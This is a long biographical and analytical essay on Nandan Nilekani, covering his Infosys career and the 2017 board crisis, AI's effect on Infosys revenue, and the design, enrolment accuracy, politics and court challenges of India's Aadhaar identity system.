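# Nandan Nilekani: From Infosys Co-founder to Architect of Aadhaar

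## Infosys: co-founder, chief executive and returning chairman

Nandan Nilekani, born in Bangalore (now Bengaluru) in 1955, is an Indian software entrepreneur. He is one of the seven founders of Infosys, among India's largest IT services companies, and now chairs its board. Outside the software industry people know him mostly for Aadhaar, the 12-digit identity number that the Indian government issues to residents and links to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. He ran the agency that built it, and has since backed shared digital systems for payments, schooling and public services. In outline:

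- 1978: joins Patni Computer Systems after an electrical engineering degree at IIT Bombay
- 1981: founds Infosys with six colleagues from Patni
- 2002 to 2007: chief executive of Infosys, then co-chairman
- 2009 to 2014: first chairman of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the agency that issues Aadhaar numbers
- 2014: stands for parliament in Bangalore South for the Congress party, and loses
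- 2017: returns to Infosys as non-executive chairman
- 2023: becomes co-chair of a G20 task force on digital public infrastructure
- 2026: heads a government task force on examination reform

### From Patni to Infosys

Nilekani, the son of a textile engineer, studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, one of a small group of public engineering colleges with a highly competitive entrance exam. He has since given it a good deal of money. In 1978 he applied for a job at Patni, a Bombay company that did software work for American customers. N. R. Narayana Murthy interviewed him, and Outlook India's *Nandan Nilekani, UIDAI* treats that meeting as more or less the beginning of Infosys. Three years later Murthy, Nilekani and five others (S. Gopalakrishnan, S. D. Shibulal, K. Dinesh, N. S. Raghavan and Ashok Arora) left Patni to start the firm. They began with 10,000 rupees, which Murthy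 borrowed from his wife, Sudha Murty.

Infosys sold the labour of Indian engineers, who wrote, tested and maintained software for American clients such as banks and retailers, and earned a fraction of an American salary. At first the engineers had to fly to the customer, because India required licences to import computers and telephone lines were scarce. Most of the founders spent long stretches in America working for the first client, Data Basics Corporation of New York. After the economic reforms of 1991 eased imports and satellite links improved, the company could do most of its work in India.

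Infosys called its way of working the Global Delivery Model. A small team at the client's office worked out what the client wanted and helped put the finished system into use. A larger team in India wrote and tested the code, often while the client slept. By the mid-2000s, engineers in India worked roughly two-thirds of the hours that Infosys billed and brought in about half the revenue. An hour at the client's office therefore sold for about twice as much as an hour in India. The gap in wages was much wider, so the hours worked in India were more profitable. Under this model, Infosys had to hire more people to sell more work.

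Murthy led the company for its first 21 years, while the other founders divided the engineering, delivery, quality and personnel work. Nilekani handled the customer-facing work. *Nandan Nilekani* (Shoba, 2026) describes him as the outward-facing strategist and salesman, who later promoted India as a dependable place to send technology work. He was managing director, president and chief operating officer before he became chief executive.

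Nilekani also inspired the title of Thomas Friedman's bestseller *The World Is Flat* (2005). In early 2004 Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, visited the Infosys campus to film a documentary, and Nilekani told him that the playing field was "being leveled". Nilekani meant that companies had spent heavily on cables and computers, and software now let people divide an intellectual task and send the pieces anywhere, so engineers in Bangalore could compete for work that had once stayed in America. The book's title claims much more than the remark did, since American companies hired Infosys largely because wages were lower in Bangalore than in the United States.

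### Chief executive, 2002 to 2007

Nilekani took over from Murthy in March 2002, when the dot-com crash had left American companies looking for savings and low-cost engineering was easier to sell. Infosys's revenue grew by around 41% a year over the next five years, from about 545 million dollars in the year to March 2002 to about 3.1 billion in the year to March 2007, shortly before he handed over to Gopalakrishnan. The workforce grew even faster, from about 10,700 people to about 72,000, so revenue per employee fell somewhat. Almost all of this growth came from hiring rather than acquisitions, at a pace few companies had managed.

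Infosys grew about as fast under Nilekani as its largest Indian rival, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), so much of its growth may reflect the expansion of the industry rather than his leadership. Between the years to March 2003 and March 2007, revenue grew to a little over four times its starting level at both companies, from about $754 million to $3.1 billion at Infosys and from over $1 billion to about $4.3 billion at TCS. Cognizant, an American company that did most of its work in India, grew faster than either, from about $178 million in 2001 to $1.4 billion in 2006, though from a much smaller base.

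Infosys's sixfold rise in revenue therefore came mainly from the growth of the industry. Any competent firm that recruited in India and sold in America did well in those years, and TCS, a bigger rival, grew nearly as much. Nilekani may still have contributed, since Infosys kept up with TCS while hiring 60,000 people, and customers needed someone they could trust before handing their payroll systems to strangers on another continent. But his contribution can't be measured from revenue alone. *Fortune* still named him Asia's businessman of the year for 2003, and the Indian government gave him the Padma Bhushan, a high civilian award, in 2006.

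### The crisis of 2017

Nilekani left in July 2009 to run UIDAI. Growth slowed while Gopalakrishnan and then Shibulal served as chief executive, and in 2014 the board chose the first chief executive from outside the founding group, Vishal Sikka, a former technology chief of the German software company SAP. He took charge that August and ran Infosys largely from California. The founders gave up their executive posts, but they and their families still held nearly 13% of the shares, and Murthy still had views on how the company was run.

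Early in 2017 those opinions became public. Three things bothered the founders:

- **Pay.** The board had approved a package that could bring Sikka about 11 million dollars a year, in a company whose founders had made a point of modest salaries at the top.
- **Severance.** Rajiv Bansal, the chief financial officer, left in 2015 with a promise of about 17.4 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or two years' pay. Infosys paid part of it and then stopped. Murthy asked in public whether the company was buying silence.
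- **Panaya.** In 2015 Infosys had bought this Israeli software firm for about 200 million dollars. Anonymous letters to India's market regulator alleged that the price was too high and that there were conflicts of interest behind it.

Critics linked the severance to the acquisition because Bansal had been finance chief when the deal went through. The board hired the American law firm Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher to investigate, and in June 2017 announced that the lawyers had found no evidence of wrongdoing. The board published a summary of their report, but Murthy wanted the full text.

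On 18 August Sikka resigned, complaining of "false, baseless, malicious and increasingly personal attacks". The board took his side and blamed Murthy, the company's best-known founder, by name. The shares fell by almost a tenth in a day. Infosys now had no permanent chief executive, and a group of large fund managers wrote to the board asking for Nilekani's return.

Nilekani came back on 24 August as non-executive chairman. R. Seshasayee, the chairman, left the board the same day, along with Sikka and two other directors, Jeffrey Lehman and John Etchemendy. Ravi Venkatesan stepped down as co-chairman but stayed on as a director. Shoba quotes Nilekani as explaining that he was chosen because he was "acceptable to all the parties", which is modest and probably accurate. He was a founder, so Murthy could hardly object, and he had been away for eight years, so nobody could blame him for Panaya.

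Nilekani then had the awkward task of ruling on a complaint by his own co-founder, Murthy. In October 2017 the board under Nilekani reported that it had reviewed the investigations again and agreed with their finding that the allegations had no merit. It still declined to publish the full report, and Murthy answered that his questions remained open. Nilekani had strong social reasons to vindicate Murthy and did not, which counts in favour of the finding. But shareholders had to take the board's word about a document that only the board and its advisers had seen, which was what Murthy had objected to in June.

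Later events gave some support to the critics' complaints about poor judgement, but none to allegations of fraud. In April 2018 Infosys put Panaya up for sale and wrote down its value. That September an arbitrator ordered the company to pay Bansal the roughly 12 crore rupees it had withheld, with interest. In 2019 Infosys paid a small sum to settle the regulator's case over how it had disclosed the severance agreement.

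In December 2017 the board named Salil Parekh, an executive at the French consultancy Capgemini, as chief executive from January 2018. Nilekani moved the centre of power back from California to Bengaluru. The public quarrel stopped. Parekh has stayed longer than Sikka did, and revenue has grown from about 10.9 billion dollars in the year to March 2018 to 20.2 billion in the year to March 2026, about 8% a year.

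In September 2019 a group of unnamed staff calling themselves "Ethical Employees" wrote to the board, alleging that Parekh and the finance chief, Nilanjan Roy, were using improper accounting to raise short-term profits and hiding details of large contracts from the auditors and the board. The letter became public in October, and the shares dropped 16% in a day. Nilekani left the inquiry to the board's audit committee, which hired outside lawyers and accountants, but he told analysts before it finished that not even God could change the company's numbers. In January 2020 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of financial impropriety or executive misconduct. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had opened its own investigation because Infosys shares trade in New York, closed it that spring without taking action. The Commission's decision is more persuasive than the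 committee's finding because the Commission had no stake in whether the chairman was right.

### Will AI replace the IT services company?

Automated coding is a problem for a business that grows by hiring programmers. Infosys saw the technology coming early, and under Sikka it pledged support to OpenAI when it was founded in December 2015. In the chairman's speech to the annual meeting on 23 June 2026, Nilekani (2026) put the investors' question bluntly: if coding becomes automated, why does anyone need Infosys?

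The answer was that writing code is only part of the job. A large company runs on decades of old systems, and someone has to fit new software to them, test it, secure it, and keep the data compliant with the rules the company must follow. AI makes replacing the old systems more urgent and makes custom software cheaper than ready-made software, both of which mean more work for a firm that builds software. "AI will not replace companies like ours," Nilekani told the shareholders, adding that it would amplify those that adapt quickly. That addition is a hedge, because if an IT services company shrinks, one can always conclude that it adapted too slowly.

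He repeated the argument more forcefully on 13 October at a Bloomberg forum in New Delhi. He called predictions of doom for such companies "disaster marketing" and said more work was on its way, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI Will Not Destroy Jobs, India Can Lead Global AI Adoption* (2026) reports that he based this on an estimate that technology makes up only about 30% of a typical project, while governance, safeguards and business requirements make up the rest. Even if that is right, the estimate covers the whole project, and the client's own managers may well do much of the other 70%. The effect on Infosys depends on how much of its own billing is for programming and testing, which the 30% figure doesn't show.

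The speech also described an "AI-first services opportunity" of 300 to 400 billion dollars by 2030. Infosys (2026) had used the same figure in February, crediting a report by Nasscom, the trade association that lobbies for the Indian software industry, and McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. The estimate covers the whole market, of which Infosys would get a share.

It is also a gross figure, which is the main objection to it. When AI lets three engineers do the work of five, a client that pays for engineers' time will want to pay for three. That lost revenue has to be subtracted from the new revenue to show whether the company is better off. *Infosys AI Day 2026* (Mudgill, 2026) pointed out that management had estimated the opportunity for investors but not the loss. By October, the company's forecasts did reflect the loss. Jayesh Sanghrajka, the chief financial officer, blamed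 the lower guidance partly on pricing pressure from tougher competition and from clients who expected more productivity for their money.

The results Sanghrajka was discussing are the best test so far. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* that revenue for July to September 2026 rose 10.7% in rupees, mostly because the rupee lost value. In constant currency, which strips out changes in exchange rates, revenue rose 1.5% on a year earlier.

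| Period | Revenue growth, constant currency |
|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | 3.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 2.4% |
| July to September 2026 | 1.5% |
| Forecast, year to March 2027 | 1 to 2% (earlier 1.5 to 3%) |

Even the 1.5% may overstate the older business's growth, since Infosys had recently completed its purchase of two American consulting firms, whose sales presumably now count towards the total. TCS grew slightly faster in the same quarter, by 2.8% according to Dutta (2026). AI isn't the only cause of the slowdown. Sanghrajka also cited weak spending by retailers and technology companies, and Infosys's sales to the technology sector fell by 17.3%.

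Infosys had 332,542 employees at the end of September 2026, 551 more than the 331,991 Kannan (2025) reported a year earlier in *Amid IT layoffs, Infosys adds over 8000 employees in Q2*. The company still hires about 20,000 graduates a year, so the crude prediction that programmers would disappear has failed so far. But it's hard to call this amplification when headcount is flat and revenue is barely growing. Nilekani may not expect the jobs to grow anyway. In August, Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026) reported his prediction that large Indian corporations would cut jobs because of automation and AI, and that millions of small businesses would do the hiring. That is compatible with the October statement about "more work" if Infosys gets more work and does it with fewer people, though most listeners probably didn't understand it that way.

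The split between AI and other revenue is probably the most important figure to watch at Infosys. AI work made up 10.5% of revenue in the September quarter, up from the 8.2% Infosys (2026) had reported for the quarter before, and AI revenue grew 29% in those three months. That means all other revenue shrank by roughly 2% in a single quarter. The rate is imprecise because the published figures are rounded and Infosys decides what to call AI. Some of the decline may just be old work under a new name. If it isn't, the business that Nilekani helped to build, which still brings in about nine-tenths of revenue, is already getting smaller, and AI work is growing just fast enough to make up for the decline.

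## Designing Aadhaar and enrolling 600 million people, 2009 to 2014

### The problem and the book

When Nilekani left Infosys in 2009, India had no equivalent of the American Social Security number. Many people had a ration card or a voter card, but no single document worked everywhere, and many of the poor had no document. *The I.D. Man* (Parker, 2011) put the number of income taxpayers at 33 million and of passport holders at 60 million, out of 1.2 billion people. Nilekani told Braverman and Kuntz in *For every citizen, an identity* that labourers who moved from a village to a city could struggle to open a bank account, buy a mobile connection or get a job.

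The state also lost much of what it spent on the poor. *The Evolution of India's UID Program* (Zelazny, 2012) cites a Planning Commission finding that 58% of subsidised grain never reached the intended households. Some of this leakage went to "ghosts", invented people on the welfare rolls, and to people who had registered twice. A unique number can stop both, but it can't stop shopkeepers from selling the grain illegally or help poor families whom officials have left off the list. The economist Reetika Khera made this last point to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Finance, blaming exclusion mostly on central caps on the number of households that could count as poor (*The National Identification Authority of India Bill, 2010*, 2011). The government began the project without a cost-benefit study, which might have shown how much of the leakage a unique number could prevent.

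Nilekani had argued for a national identity number in *Imagining India* (2008), a bestseller about the country's economic future. It mainly argues that India's huge young population, which earlier governments had treated as a burden, could make the country rich if the state opened schools, cities, jobs and markets to ordinary people. One of its proposals, the identity number, would let the state pay benefits directly to people instead of subsidising goods that passed through many hands. In a farewell blog post, reprinted in *At Infosys, the World was his Oyster* (2017), Nilekani called unique identity "one of the key steps" towards reform that included the poor.

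The government began work on an identity scheme before Nilekani was involved. It approved one for poor families in March 2006, and in November 2008 a group of ministers decided to set up UIDAI. The agency started in January 2009 with a planned core staff of 115 and had no chairman for its first five months.

### A ministry offered and withdrawn

Nilekani nearly became minister of human resource development, which in India meant education. In May 2009, on the day the Congress party won re-election, its rising leader Rahul Gandhi telephoned to ask whether he would like the job. *Only PM Modi, Sonia Gandhi Questioned This About Aadhaar* (Singh, 2019) gives Nilekani's account of what followed. He consulted his colleagues at Infosys and accepted. On the morning of the swearing-in, someone rang to ask if he was in Delhi. He was in Bangalore, and while he was looking for a flight, Gandhi called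 again to say the appointment was off. Nilekani guesses that Sonia Gandhi, the party's president, thought a businessman wouldn't understand the poor, and that Prime Minister Manmohan Singh thought the ministry too political for a technocrat.

Singh then asked whether Nilekani might do something else and, according to Shoba Nilekani, proposed the identity project. The government announced the appointment on 25 June, and Nilekani took office in July with the rank of cabinet minister. The rank mattered because he would have to negotiate with ministers and state governments that had no obligation to help him.

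Nilekani recruited technologists from outside government and paired them with career civil servants. Ram Sewak Sharma, an administrator who also wrote software, became the first director general and ran the agency day to day. Srikanth Nadhamuni headed technology, and Pramod Varma was the chief architect of the software. Raj Mashruwala, Sanjay Jain, Vivek Raghavan and Jagdish Babu also worked on the system. Nilekani set the direction, found the people and handled the politics, a role that "Architect of Aadhaar" fairly describes, although others did the engineering.

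### The design

Parker reports that the team settled much of the design within weeks. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014) explains the reasoning in hindsight.

UIDAI issues a number rather than a card because people lose cards and forgers copy them, whereas anyone can check a number online against its owner's fingerprints. The letter that carries the number has no security features, and residents may print as many copies as they like. The digits are random, so they reveal nothing about where or when the holder was born. Checking a number requires a working connection, which much of rural India lacked in 2010, and many offices accepted the letter as though it were a card.

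The enrolment form asks for a name, an address, a gender and a date of birth or approximate age, with a phone number and email address if the person has them. UIDAI left out religion, caste and income because each extra question would have excluded some people who couldn't answer it, and because it wanted no data that could help anyone profile residents. But the state governments and banks that organised enrolment could add their own questions at the same sitting, and the Standing Committee on Finance found them collecting ration card and tax numbers.

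Any legal resident can get an Aadhaar number, citizen or not. Proving citizenship would have required documents that the poorest citizens lacked, so Aadhaar shows who someone is and confers no rights. Of the design choices, this one caused the most political trouble, including a later fight with the Home Ministry.

UIDAI chose its biometrics for their accuracy in deduplication, the search for applicants who are already on file. Fingerprint systems elsewhere had reached 99% accuracy, but only with up to 50 million people. UIDAI's advisers expected ten fingerprints and a photograph to be about 95% accurate with 1.2 billion people, partly because manual work wears fingerprints down. They suggested adding iris scans. In 2010 UIDAI tested this in rural parts of three states, enrolling about 75,000 people and then 60,000 of them again three weeks later, so that it knew which records should match.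 Fingerprints and irises together were more than ten times as accurate as either alone. Scanning both eyes took less than a minute.

Finally, UIDAI left the uses of the number to other agencies. A bank or a pension office can ask whether a person matches a number, and UIDAI answers yes or no. In a separate service, the resident can authorise UIDAI to send their name, address and photograph. The bank may store the Aadhaar number in its own files, but UIDAI doesn't store the account number or learn what the transaction was for. Nilekani argued that nobody would hold the whole picture of a person's life. UIDAI's database doesn't hold it, but two agencies that store the same number for the same person can join their files far more easily than before. When the committee raised this, the Planning Ministry replied that a data protection law, which India didn't have, should deal with it.

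### From the enrolment camp to the bank

A farm labourer with no papers could enrol at a camp organised by a registrar, usually a state department or a bank, and run by an enrolment agency. An introducer, who had an Aadhaar number and the registrar's approval, vouched for her. The operator typed in her details while a second screen showed them to her, and read them aloud if she couldn't read. Then the operator scanned ten fingers and both eyes and took a photograph. If a finger was missing, a supervisor had to sign for the exception. The operator also signed with a fingerprint, and the laptop encrypted the file before saving it, all without an internet connection.

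The enrolment agency later uploads the applicant's file to UIDAI's data centres. Software checks that nobody has tampered with it and looks for people with similar details, which catches many of those who enrolled twice because their letter was slow to come. The software then performs full biometric deduplication, comparing the applicant with everybody on file. With 600 million people enrolled and a million applicants a day, that meant 600 trillion comparisons daily. If the software reports a match, two other matching systems can check it, and staff look at the doubtful cases. If there is no match, the applicant is given an Aadhaar number, made up of eleven random digits and a twelfth that helps catch typing errors, and the post office delivers the letter.

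Some years later she wants to withdraw money from a bank agent in her village. She gives her number and puts a finger on a scanner, and UIDAI's computers compare the print only with those stored under her number. This process, called authentication, takes one comparison instead of hundreds of millions, but it relies on weaker evidence because it uses one or two fingers instead of ten fingers and two eyes. UIDAI knew that authentication would sometimes reject the right person. It advised agencies to allow several attempts and keep another method ready, but didn't require them to do either.

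### How enrolment went so fast

Ranjana Sonawane, a villager from Tembhli in Maharashtra, received the first Aadhaar number on 29 September 2010, about 14 months after Nilekani started. Three months later UIDAI was enrolling 40,000 people a day, and by the end of 2011 it could process a million a day.

With a few hundred staff, UIDAI was too small to enrol 600 million people itself, so it wrote the software and the rules and left enrolment to other organisations. At the end of 2011 it had 59 registrars, 83 enrolment agencies, 36,000 active enrolment stations and 87,000 certified operators. It published specifications for scanners and certified any maker's device that met them, so agencies could choose among makers. For deduplication it hired three competing suppliers and paid them for each successful check instead of buying their software outright. Faster, more accurate suppliers got more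 of the work, and UIDAI could drop one without stopping the system. It also opened the authentication interface to outside developers, which gave banks and phone companies a reason to want more people enrolled.

Nilekani had learned at Infosys how to grow by adding people to a standard process, and Aadhaar enrolment clearly grew in a similar way. Unlike Infosys, which had to employ its engineers, UIDAI never employed the enrolment operators.

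"We pay them based on how many people they enroll," Nilekani told Braverman and Kuntz in 2012, explaining why he tracked operators so closely. This drove the pace of enrolment, but it rewarded careless work as much as quick work. Biometric Update's *Phase II of Aadhaar aims to ramp up enrollment* (2013) reports that, after a later check, UIDAI cancelled 384,000 of the roughly 410,000 numbers it had issued under the exception for people without usable biometrics, or more than nine in ten. The cancelled numbers were only about 0.14% of the 283 million people enrolled by early 2013, but they show that operators had found a weakness in the enrolment system.

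The cost per person was low. Zelazny estimated the whole project would cost about 180 billion rupees (3.4 billion dollars), or 150 rupees (a little under three dollars) for each of 1.2 billion people. By March 2014 UIDAI had spent roughly 44 billion rupees and issued about 600 million numbers. That is around 73 rupees each, about half the estimate, not counting whatever the registrars spent from their own budgets.

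### How accurate was it?

In January 2012 UIDAI published *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, which reported a test of its deduplication software on a database of 84 million people. The software can wrongly report that a new applicant is already on file, an error called a false match, and UIDAI may then refuse an honest person a number. It can also miss a duplicate, which lets somebody get a second number.

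Nadhamuni's slides, *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, give the raw counts. Of 4 million enrolments, 2,309 produced a false match, which UIDAI gave as 0.057%. At that rate, staff would have to review about 570 innocent applicants in every million. Of about 32,000 known duplicates, the software missed 11, or 0.035%. UIDAI estimated that one enrolment in 200 was a repeat, mostly by impatient people rather than cheats. Enrolling 1.2 billion people would then bring about 6 million repeats, of which some 2,100 would go undetected. Because 11 is a small count, the true miss rate could be nearly twice as high, but even 4,000 duplicate Aadhaar numbers would hardly matter in a country of India's size.

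UIDAI also reported that only 0.14% of people lacked usable biometrics, meaning they had neither usable fingerprints nor usable irises. An expert had told the parliamentary committee that up to 15% of Indians would fail to enrol with fingerprints. The two figures aren't quite comparable, but Nadhamuni's slides put poor fingerprints at only 2.9%. The test covered enrolment, however, and couldn't show how often one worn finger would fail at a shop counter.

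False matches get more common as the database grows, because each new applicant faces more comparisons. Hans Verghese Mathews of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore, worked out by how much. Suppose that a comparison between two different people goes wrong with chance x. It goes right with chance 1 − x, and n comparisons all go right with chance (1 − x)^n. The chance of at least one false match with n people on file is therefore

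1 − (1 − x)^n

Mathews, in *Biometric identification*, set this equal to UIDAI's measured rate at 84 million and solved for x. The result is about 6.9 × 10⁻¹², or one error in 145 billion comparisons. That is superb matching, but with the same x the formula gives the following rates as the database fills up:

| People on file | False match rate | Reviews per million enrolments |
|---|---|---|
| 84 million (measured) | 0.057% | 570 |
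| 300 million | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 600 million | 0.41% | 4,100 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.82% | 8,200 |

Mathews expected about 4.9 million false matches over the whole enrolment. The share of reported matches that were false would rise from about 6% among the first 100 million people to 61% among the last 100 million, so reviewers who started by confirming real duplicates would end up mostly clearing innocent people.

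The calculation assumes that errors in different comparisons are independent, an assumption Mathews describes as standard for biometric systems. Its other assumption, that x stays the same, is weaker because UIDAI could improve its software or require a closer resemblance before declaring a match, although a stricter test also misses more duplicates.

Mathews (2016) brought the critique to a wider audience in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process*, and UIDAI responded in *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016) by alleging "serious mathematical errors". In *A request for specifics* (2016), Mathews asked what the errors were. UIDAI answered that projecting from a single measurement can mislead, especially when a system combines fingerprints and irises, and that manual review ensured nobody lost a number to a false match. Prakash (2016), a colleague of Mathews, then pointed out that in UIDAI's own 2012 report the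 rate grew linearly with the database. Linear growth from the measured figure also gives 0.82% at 1.2 billion.

Mathews was right about the mathematics, on the evidence that UIDAI had published. But UIDAI was probably right that it could cope. If each review takes ten minutes, 8,200 a day would occupy about 170 people, a small number for this project. UIDAI offered an assurance but no figures about how often the reviewers were wrong. It also had not published a false match rate for the larger database when Prakash wrote.

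### Resistance inside the state

The Home Ministry was building its own compulsory register, the National Population Register, which grew out of the census and, like Aadhaar, collected fingerprints. The ministry meant to use it to determine who was a citizen. P. Chidambaram, the home minister, objected to UIDAI's reliance on outside registrars, and his ministry cited people who had obtained numbers with false affidavits. The dispute was partly a turf war, but the objection had substance, because a register used to decide citizenship needs stricter checks than a number used only to identify people, and UIDAI had deliberately made its checks easy to pass. Outlook's *Aadhar, A Few Basic Issues* reports that the finance minister and the prime minister's office backed Nilekani. In January 2012 the cabinet split the country between the two agencies and raised UIDAI's share from 200 million people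 to 600 million.

Nilekani lobbied the states one by one. Narendra Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat and a leading figure in the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had held up the scheme there. Nilekani went to see him for a half-hour meeting, stayed for an hour and a half listening to his life story, and by his own account had the approval as soon as he left. He told Braverman and Kuntz that he wanted a "coalition of the positive" made up of banks, phone companies and others with a stake in the project. He also wanted to enroll people quickly, because the more people had numbers, the harder it would be for a later government to stop the scheme.

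UIDAI operated under an executive order, and in December 2010 the government introduced a bill to give it a basis in law. The Standing Committee on Finance rejected the bill a year later. The committee's chairman, Yashwant Sinha, belonged to the opposition BJP, but only four of its 31 members dissented. The committee objected that illegal immigrants could get numbers, that agencies were duplicating one another's work, that nobody had done a proper feasibility study and that the technology was "untested, unreliable". It wanted a data protection law first, and thought it improper for the government to go ahead with the scheme while parliament was still considering the bill.

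The accuracy test, published a month later, resolved much of the complaint about technology but had no bearing on the legal one. The attorney general had advised that the government may act without a specific law unless parliament forbids it, and that UIDAI would have to stop if parliament said so. Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher who testified to the committee, replied that this couldn't justify infringing constitutional rights. Her argument was stronger for a scheme that took fingerprints from hundreds of millions of people, because no statute set penalties for its misuse or limited what officials could demand the number for.

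The government continued enrolling people without passing the bill. UIDAI had issued about 100 million numbers when the committee reported, and it issued some 500 million more before Nilekani resigned in March 2014. Parliament did not pass an Aadhaar law until 2016.

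## The 2014 election and the disputes over what Aadhaar did

### Bangalore South

Nilekani joined the Congress party on 9 March 2014 and resigned from UIDAI four days later, according to an official reply quoted in Moneylife's *Will Nandan Nilekani be held accountable for violating service conduct rules*. Critics said he had breached the conduct rules by running a government agency while a member of the ruling party. He stood in Bangalore South against Ananth Kumar of the BJP, who had held the seat since 1996.

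Kumar won by 228,575 votes, with 56.9% to Nilekani's 36.4%. Nilekani conceded while officials were still counting, and Rediff's *Nilekani concedes defeat as counting progresses* (2014) quotes his promise to go on working for the city and the party. He soon gave up active politics. In an interview with the television channel NDTV (2016), he called the defeat "quite mortifying" and said he had no "competitive advantage" in politics. He thought voters didn't see politicians as people who solve problems, so elections came down to caste and religion. Lokmat Times' *Contesting elections was big mistake, says Nilekani* (2019) reports that he called his candidacy a "big mistake".

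Nilekani may have been too hard on himself and on the voters, because a better campaigner would probably have lost too. Congress fell to 44 of 543 seats that year, its worst result until then. Nilekani got about 405,000 votes, slightly more than the party's candidate five years earlier, while Kumar gained almost 200,000.

### How Aadhaar survived

The BJP had attacked Aadhaar before the election, and Parth (2014), in *Aadhaar set for a makeover*, expected the party to turn it into a card for citizens only. In June the new government dissolved the cabinet committee that oversaw UIDAI. Narayan (2014), in *Unique Identification Authority may be restructured, redefined*, reported that the home minister, Rajnath Singh, had already hinted at merging the agency with his ministry's population register.

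*Modi, Nilekani And Aadhaar* (Aiyar, 2017) describes what happened next. On 23 June Ram Sewak Sharma, formerly UIDAI's director general, briefed Modi on what the electronics department could do. Modi wanted civil servants to come to work on time, and had heard that Sharma once made officials in Jharkhand clock in with Aadhaar and their fingerprints. Modi asked for the same system in every central government office. Over lunch a few days later, Sharma urged Nilekani to see the prime minister. Arun Jaitley, the finance minister, advised Nilekani to approach Modi directly because Modi disliked intermediaries.

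Nilekani and Modi met on 1 July for half an hour. Nilekani argued that Aadhaar could cut corruption and save a great deal of subsidy money, and Modi asked about migrants and the pending court cases. Two days later the Home Ministry was still preparing the merger. On 5 July Modi decided to keep Aadhaar, and Rediff's *How Aadhar got a lifeline* (2014) reports that he wanted a billion people enrolled as soon as possible.

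Nilekani told NDTV that the meeting supplied perhaps the last five per cent of Modi's conviction. That sounds about right, since Modi had ordered the attendance system a week before they met. Sharma deserves much of the credit for that order. The expected savings, which nobody had measured, also mattered. *Rs 50k crore a year* (Singh, 2014) gives them as Modi's reason for backing the scheme.

### The Aadhaar Act and the courts

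Aadhaar still had no law of its own. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had challenged it in the Supreme Court in 2012, and from September 2013 the court ordered several times that nobody should lose a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number. Khera (2019) writes in *Aadhaar* that officials regularly violated these orders and that the court never issued a contempt notice.

In March 2016 Jaitley introduced a new Aadhaar bill as a "money bill", a category meant for taxation and public spending. India's upper house, where the BJP had no majority, can suggest changes to a money bill but can't block it. It proposed five amendments, which the lower house rejected the same day, and the bill became law. The act let the government require Aadhaar for any benefit paid from central funds. It also let private companies use the number, which is hard to describe as public spending.

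In 2017 the government extended Aadhaar well beyond welfare by telling people to link it to their tax numbers, bank accounts and mobile phones. Khera thinks this changed the politics of Aadhaar, because middle-class people now had to deal with the misspelt names and failed fingerprint scans that had troubled the poor for years.

Government lawyers argued in the Puttaswamy case that the constitution guarantees no right to privacy. Nine judges considered only that question and ruled unanimously in August 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right. The state may limit it only through a law with a legitimate aim, and only as far as that aim requires.

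Five judges applied that test to Aadhaar on 26 September 2018. Four upheld most of the act and its passage as a money bill. The government could still require Aadhaar for welfare and income tax. But the majority struck down the provision that let companies demand the number under a contract, along with the orders linking it to bank accounts and phones. Schools could not require it for admission, and UIDAI could keep authentication records for only six months instead of five years.

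D. Y. Chandrachud, the dissenting judge, would have struck down the whole act. He called its passage as a money bill a "fraud on the Constitution", because the upper house exists to check the lower one. He also held that the government hadn't shown that it needed such an intrusive system, that linking databases through one number made it possible to profile people, and that an entitlement to food shouldn't depend on whether a machine recognises a fingerprint. He would have given parliament a year to pass a proper law, and had the data destroyed if it didn't. Khera notes that a Jamaican court later relied on the dissent to strike down a similar scheme.

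His point about the money bill seems to me the hardest to answer. In November 2019 another bench of the court also doubted the majority's reasoning on money bills and referred the question to seven judges, who had not heard it by the time Chandrachud retired as chief justice in 2024.

Parliament soon restored some of the access to Aadhaar that the court had taken away from companies. A 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar to identify customers who consent, and rules issued in January 2025 let other private firms apply to use authentication. Supporters say consent resolves the court's objection, but Khera says the 2019 amendment contradicts the ruling. The strength of the consent argument depends largely on whether customers who refuse are really offered another way to open an account.

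### What happened at the ration shops

The best evidence on welfare comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Its ration shops sell cheap grain under a national scheme that covers about 800 million people. Dealers can steal grain by giving a household less than it is due, or by recording a sale that never took place. A fingerprint check can't prevent the first kind of theft, because the customer is present.

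The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce fingerprint checks in random order across 132 sub-districts, 87 of them early and 45 later. Their sample represented 15.1 million people. *Balancing corruption and exclusion* reports that the checks alone did nothing to reduce leakage. Exclusion rose by 2.4%, mostly among households that hadn't linked a ration card to Aadhaar, and people made more wasted trips to the shop.

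Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and colleagues had reached the same conclusion, "pain without gain", from a survey of 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages in June 2017. The Wire reports an initial finding that 10 to 15% of people were shut out. That is much higher than the experiment's 2.4%, but the survey counted everyone who was missing out, while the experiment measured only the increase over places without the checks.

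The economists disagree about what came next. In July 2017 Jharkhand began a policy called reconciliation, which reduced each dealer's delivery by the grain the dealer should still have had in stock, according to the machine's records. If a woman entitled to 20 kg didn't collect it in June, the dealer got 20 kg less in July. This makes it harder for the dealer to steal her share. But Jharkhand applied the policy to up to 11 months of past records at once. The average dealer in the early areas should have had a month's worth of grain in stock, though many had already sold theirs.

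Deliveries fell sharply. In the first month, about two-thirds of the cut came out of leakage and a third out of what households received. Over four months, 51% came out of leakage and 49% out of what households received. In July alone, an additional 1.6 million people in the early areas, 13% of beneficiaries there, got nothing. After complaints from dealers and customers, the state dropped the policy within four months. It reinstated the policy in August 2018.

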